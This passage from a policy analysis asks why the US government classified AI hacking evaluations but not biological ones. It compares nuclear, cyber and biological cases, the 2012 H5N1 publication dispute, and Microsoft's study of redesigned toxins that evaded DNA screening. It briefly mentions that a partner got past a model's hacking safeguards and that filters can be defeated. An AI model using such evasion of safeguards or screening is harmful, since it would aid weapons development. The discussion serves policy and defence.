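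SecureBio develops such tests, so its proposals would increase demand for its own work. Scores on its capability index have risen across generations of models, but better tests would not settle the dispute over those obstacles. SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who declares that a model has crossed a threshold, what happens next and whether some capabilities need firm limits. Officials might consider classification once a model had crossed the threshold, and they would have to decide under pressure if they had settled nothing in advance. Panjabi likewise wants triggers agreed before a crisis.

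Scott Alexander hoped that alarm about hacking would leave a regulatory framework ready for biology, and so far this has partly happened. The June executive order set up reviews of unreleased models, but extending its cyber benchmark to biology would require new tests and people to interpret them. SecureBio's forecast is more plausible because of the White House staff cuts, which the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* also criticizes.

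There may still be time to prepare. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, told the Washington Post in August that "the ultimate fears are a ways out". Experts in the same article said that moving from computer to laboratory is a major hurdle for now, but that it could become easier as companies automate their laboratories.

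## What made classification more or less likely

In April 2026, Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at breaking into software. About two months later, President Trump ordered a classified test of AI hacking ability. By early December 2026, the government had announced no classified test for biology or chemistry. The secret tests of Claude on nuclear topics, which began in April 2024, are a third case for comparison.

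| | Nuclear tests | Cyber capability | Biological and chemical designations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Unknown, because nobody published the results | Strong: models found and exploited real software flaws | Mixed: uplift in planning, but no significant effect in the one large laboratory trial |
| Existing secrecy law | Born secret, whoever creates the information | Ordinary classification, for the government's own information | Same as for cyber |
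| Responsible agency | NNSA | NSA | No single agency; CAISI tests with developers' consent |
| Speed of possible harm | Slow, because a weapon needs rare materials | Almost immediate | Slow to prepare, but a disease could then spread by itself |
| Outcome | Secret results; Claude stayed on sale | Classified benchmark, and an export order that lasted 18 days | Company safeguards and voluntary tests |

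The government does not appear to have classified a commercial model in any of these fields. The cases differ in how secret the government kept its own tests and whether it acted against a model already on sale.

Comparing three cases is not enough to isolate a cause. Hacking differs from biology in the evidence, the agency and the speed of harm, so any of these could explain the outcome, as could something missing from the table, such as who was in office. The cases also affected one another, since officials who spent the summer of 2026 writing rules about hacking had less time for biology. But the comparison can still weaken an explanation. If a supposed obstacle to secrecy in biology was also present for hacking or nuclear weapons, and the government acted there anyway, that obstacle does not fully explain the outcome in biology.

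### Evidence that officials could check

The best-supported explanation is that testers can demonstrate hacking ability directly but have to infer most biological danger. OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A tester can run the attack to see whether it works, and the software's owner can confirm and repair the flaw. Nobody can responsibly check the biological threshold that way, because doing so would mean making a new weapon. Testers instead use quizzes, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks, and an official can always doubt that the results would carry over to real weapons work.

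Recent studies leave much of that doubt unresolved. The Harvard Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) cites a 2026 comparison in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It also cites a Lawrence Livermore laboratory study whose results were "consistent with skills-based uplift" but which had only ten participants. The report concludes that AI has substantially lowered the information barrier, but that a lack of hands-on skill still holds people back.

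The developers' cautious wording probably mattered less than the lack of a demonstration. Cyber findings came with caveats too. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, then concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. This example came after the June executive order, so it is not evidence of how officials reacted to hedged findings in the spring.

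The events of June are more useful evidence. On 9 June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in biology and chemistry. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted the model, and both the department and Anthropic explained the decision in terms of hacking. Officials responded publicly to a reported demonstration of a way around the model's cyber safeguards, but made no comparable public response to Anthropic's fairly firm statement about biology. That statement concerned expert teams and rested on the company's judgment, so officials may have found it unconvincing for reasons unrelated to its subject.

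### Who would be in charge

The NSA had staff who could judge a claim about hacking, and it had its own reasons to want early access to the models. Biology has no equivalent agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, which covers laboratory safety, public health and diplomacy, and the White House had lost most of its biosecurity specialists by the time the designations began.

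But the government could test models for biological risks. CAISI was already doing so, and the national laboratories had relevant expertise. Anthropic says it gave US and British government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with details of how the safeguards worked. The lack of a lead agency therefore better explains why there was no biological benchmark than why there was no restriction over biological risks. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter, without an interagency review, and it could have tried the same over biology.

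Officials could also extend the NSA's process beyond cyber abilities. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who thinks chemical and biological abilities should help determine which models are covered. He worries that the government will otherwise not see these risks until they materialize. Extending the process would make biological test scores as secret as cyber scores, and the NSA would have to borrow biologists from elsewhere.

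### The laboratory barrier

The large novice trial suggests that officials can wait to classify frontier models, because most people still fail at laboratory work even with good instructions. Experts likewise told The Philadelphia Inquirer that moving from computer to laboratory is difficult.

Physical obstacles to building a nuclear weapon have not stopped the government from controlling information as well. It has kept bomb designs secret for 80 years, even though a bomb builder also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are much harder to get than anything in an ordinary biology laboratory. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that biology has no clear equivalent of an enrichment plant, where inspectors can detect and interrupt a weapons program. This could make knowledge more important to control, because materials are harder to guard, but secrecy could equally be useless because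 so much of the knowledge is already in journals.

The barrier is also much lower for some users than others. A state program has laboratories and trained staff, so the novice trial provides little reassurance about it. Some of the hands-on work is also becoming easier to buy. Contract laboratories run experiments for clients, and automated "cloud labs" are meant to do the same from a digital design. The laboratory barrier gave officials good reason to feel less urgency in 2025 and 2026, but it is weak evidence that they will never want secrecy.

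### Safeguards

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. An official who trusted those filters and thought the weights were safe from theft would have had little to gain by classifying the model. The officials in *AI 2027* reason this way.

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market after a partner reportedly got past its safeguards against hacking. Good biological safeguards may likewise delay government action only until somebody publicly defeats them.

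Specialized biological models are even harder to reconcile with this explanation. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3% of them have any safeguards, and developers publish many for anyone to download. If officials held back from classifying chatbots mainly because of the filters, they should have been more willing to restrict models that have none. But the July 2026 policy on dangerous research largely did not restrict these models.

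### Commercial and medical value

Few companies made money from nuclear weapons, and governments kept the work inside classified programs. But private companies lead in AI and biotechnology, and the tools that could help make a weapon also help make vaccines and cancer drugs. Legitimate users quickly notice even a partial restriction, as shown by the complaints that led Anthropic to loosen Fable's biology filters in August 2026.

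Models that are good at programming are also valuable, yet in June the government accepted that every customer would lose Fable 5. That value did not prevent the restriction, but it may have helped to end it after 18 days. A model's value is a reason to leave its weights unclassified, but it is not a reason to publish its test results, because keeping a CAISI score secret would not stop anyone from using the model for drug discovery.

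Another commercial difference may have mattered more. Hacking harms companies directly, so they pay for defenses and want early warning of new attacks. The June order offered some of them such warning. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues observe that the harm from a biological attack would fall mostly on the public, not on the AI or biotechnology firm whose product contributed to it. Banks and software companies had reason to want a government program on hacking, but no industry of similar size stood to benefit from one on biology.

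### Models that nobody can recall

The US government cannot recall a model by classifying it after people in other countries have downloaded it. Scientists have also resisted restrictions on models. When Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, scientific leaders objected in an open letter, and within six months the company released the code and weights. The Chinese company ByteDance has since launched a competing model, Protenix. David Relman, a Stanford professor who worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he saw "a massive collective-action problem".

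This argument also applies to hacking, since foreign developers can train models that find software flaws, but the government created a classified benchmark anyway. Secrecy can still be worthwhile if an American model is well ahead of foreign ones, because it delays others from catching up, and the delay is more useful if defenders can take advantage of it. The argument against classification becomes stronger as the gap closes. No official has publicly said that foreign models were the reason for leaving biology unclassified, so the argument is better evidence of how useful classification would be than of why it did not happen.

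### Biology's practice of open publication

American policy has favored open publication of university science since the Cold War. President Reagan set the rule in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. These results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Unclassified research stays unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise.

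The directive followed a National Academy of Sciences study that found open science had contributed little to the transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

NSDD-189 does not protect a company's AI research, because it excludes proprietary work and industrial development. It matters here because biologists and their funders have worked under it for four decades. It also gives officials an awkward choice between leaving research open and classifying it, with no standard way to share a finding only with the people who need it.

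That gap caused trouble in 2011, when two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone recreate the work.

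The board changed its mind in March 2012. By then the World Health Organization had held a meeting on the studies, and the scientists had clarified and revised both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

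The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted it would help much with surveillance soon, since existing systems could not detect a new strain in real time.

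Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary agreed with the board, and the journals published both papers that year. His agency, the National Institutes of Health, had funded the work.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), mentioned earlier, included a procedure for classifying such research. The policy came out the day before the board announced its decision, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. But by then the H5N1 results already existed, and one set was in the Netherlands, where the Dutch government was conducting its own review. An American classification order would have come late and would not have bound everyone who had the information.

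The dispute shows how strongly biologists favor openness. One of the papers was published even though a third of the board's voting members saw a direct danger in it. Some scientists thought there should have been no debate. Zimmer quotes one who accepted that plans for a nuclear weapon might help a terrorist but argued that Fouchier's finding would enable only "more experiments". Both sides of the board agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need for them.

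### Microsoft's study of redesigned toxins

Microsoft researchers built something like that mechanism themselves. In late 2023, working only on computers, they found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of toxins that DNA suppliers' screening software failed to recognize. They treated the problem as a "zero-day", the cybersecurity term for a flaw that attackers could exploit before it is fixed. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with partners for ten months to develop fixes, and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted them. The team worked with four DNA synthesis companies on the resulting paper, which Horvitz links to in *The Paraphrase Project*.

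*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description of the work was too vague for anyone to reproduce (The Tech, 2025). Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, after the team had put the sensitive data and code under managed access.

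The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material in several tiers based on how dangerous it could be. Scientists who want access state their identity, employer and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently.

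This arrangement gave suppliers time to fix their software, let other scientists check the work and kept the most sensitive details out of the journal. A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four repaired programs still recognized the altered sequences when someone split an order into short pieces. Two did so reliably without further changes, and updated versions of the other two improved. The team, which included people from several suppliers and universities, warned that better design tools could eventually defeat this kind of screening. The team again made the sensitive data available only through IBBIS.

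Classification would have made that collaboration much harder, because IBBIS is in Geneva and one of the lead authors works at a British university. But managed access is weaker than classification in some ways. A nonprofit can't check applicants against intelligence files. It can enforce a contract, but it can't prosecute someone for a leak, as the government can when the information is classified. Another team with similar tools could also repeat the work and publish everything.

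The method also suited this problem unusually well because the flaw was in software that suppliers could repair within months. A software update could not have fixed the H5N1 problem. Temporary secrecy is easiest to justify when it lasts only until a repair is made, and many biological findings cannot be addressed that quickly.

The nonprofit NTI wants to apply a similar system to biological AI models themselves. Yassif describes its framework for tiered access. NTI plans to define risk levels and build a demonstration platform next. If such systems work, officials will have less reason to classify, because they will have an option between secrecy and full publication.

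### The case for classifying some findings

A thorough report on a dangerous model could help attackers by showing which parts of weapons development the model does well, where it makes mistakes and which methods get past its filters. Developers already leave out such details voluntarily, but a competitor or former employee may disclose them. Classification would make disclosure a crime for the people it covered.

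The likely readers of a test report include states. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such programs probably already have experts and unpublished research of their own, so they would learn little from basic advice in a test report. They would probably learn more from evidence that a model can help design something new.

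Secrecy also allows better tests. A public test can only measure whether a model knows what is in the open literature. The government could check a model's answers against information about foreign weapons programs and past plots that it cannot share with a company. The nuclear partnership worked this way, and Anthropic called the limits on sharing information between the two sides the most challenging part of the project.

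These arguments justify keeping the test and its detailed answers secret, but they do not require the government to classify the model or hide the general conclusion that it is dangerous. NNSA gave Anthropic indicators that its staff could lawfully use, and a biological agency could do the same for developers and DNA suppliers.

### The case against, and the replies to it

Biological defense depends on many people without security clearances, including vaccine researchers, hospital doctors, and staff at DNA suppliers and public health laboratories, many of them abroad. If the government had classified the Microsoft findings, the suppliers might not have been able to repair their software. If it had classified the H5N1 findings, laboratories in the countries where the virus was spreading might not have known which changes to look for.

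One reply is that most of these people need only a warning. A doctor can watch for an unusual illness without knowing which model helped design it. But a warning is less useful to people who have to build a defense. The suppliers' engineers needed examples or a precise description of altered toxins before their software could recognize them. The government could give security clearances to a few engineers at each company, but clearances take months and would exclude many foreign experts.

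Classification would also deny outside reviewers access to the evidence. Much of the criticism of the developers' evidence, including Epoch AI's, came from people who had read the developers' own reports. If the evidence were secret, findings that exaggerated or missed the danger could go uncorrected for longer. The June order already has this weakness in the cyber field. Bearman sees no role for independent evaluators in its benchmarking, and he doubts that government testers alone can keep up with the number of new models. The government can clear some outside reviewers to check the results, but they could not publish their reasons, and other scientists would have to trust them.

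The dispute is largely about whether officials can separate a useful warning from the dangerous details. In the nuclear field, they had decades of practice and a clear boundary around the subject. In biology, the same detail often helps both attackers and defenders, and the NSABB's members disagreed after reading the same papers. The case for classifying the government's own test questions and detailed answers is therefore strong, especially if the government publishes a summary, but the case for classifying wider biological research is much weaker.

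### Events that would raise the odds

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that a deliberate pandemic would almost certainly lead to "draconian research restrictions". If investigators linked an attack to an AI model, Congress might quickly pass the born-secret law that officials now lack. Such a law could cover evaluation results, model weights and scientific research. But investigators would first have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider the difficulty of doing so a serious weakness in current defenses. Linking the outbreak to a particular model would be harder still, especially if the attacker had run a downloaded model and left no records with a company. In that case, the model's weights also could not be recalled.

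If a national laboratory found that a model could fill a gap in a real weapons program that the government knew about only from intelligence, the laboratory would own the result and officials could classify it at once under existing rules. Officials would still need a new law, an export order or the company's agreement to restrict the company's model weights. This kind of finding could already have happened without the public knowing.

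**A Critical biological rating** would be the clearest public signal, but it would have no legal effect of its own. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for hacking in September 2026 and released it the same day with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical rating for biology might frighten officials more, because a disease can spread by itself. The most likely result would be urgent government testing, with the detailed results kept secret. The government would probably then use a contract or an export order to press the developer to protect its weights. OpenAI could also keep such a model for internal use, in which case outsiders might learn of the rating late or not at all.

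Government-funded training is the simplest legal route to classifying a model's weights, because existing rules already cover models that contractors train for the government and the government's own versions of commercial models that have been further trained on classified records. Officials would only have to judge that disclosure could damage national security, even if no test result was alarming.
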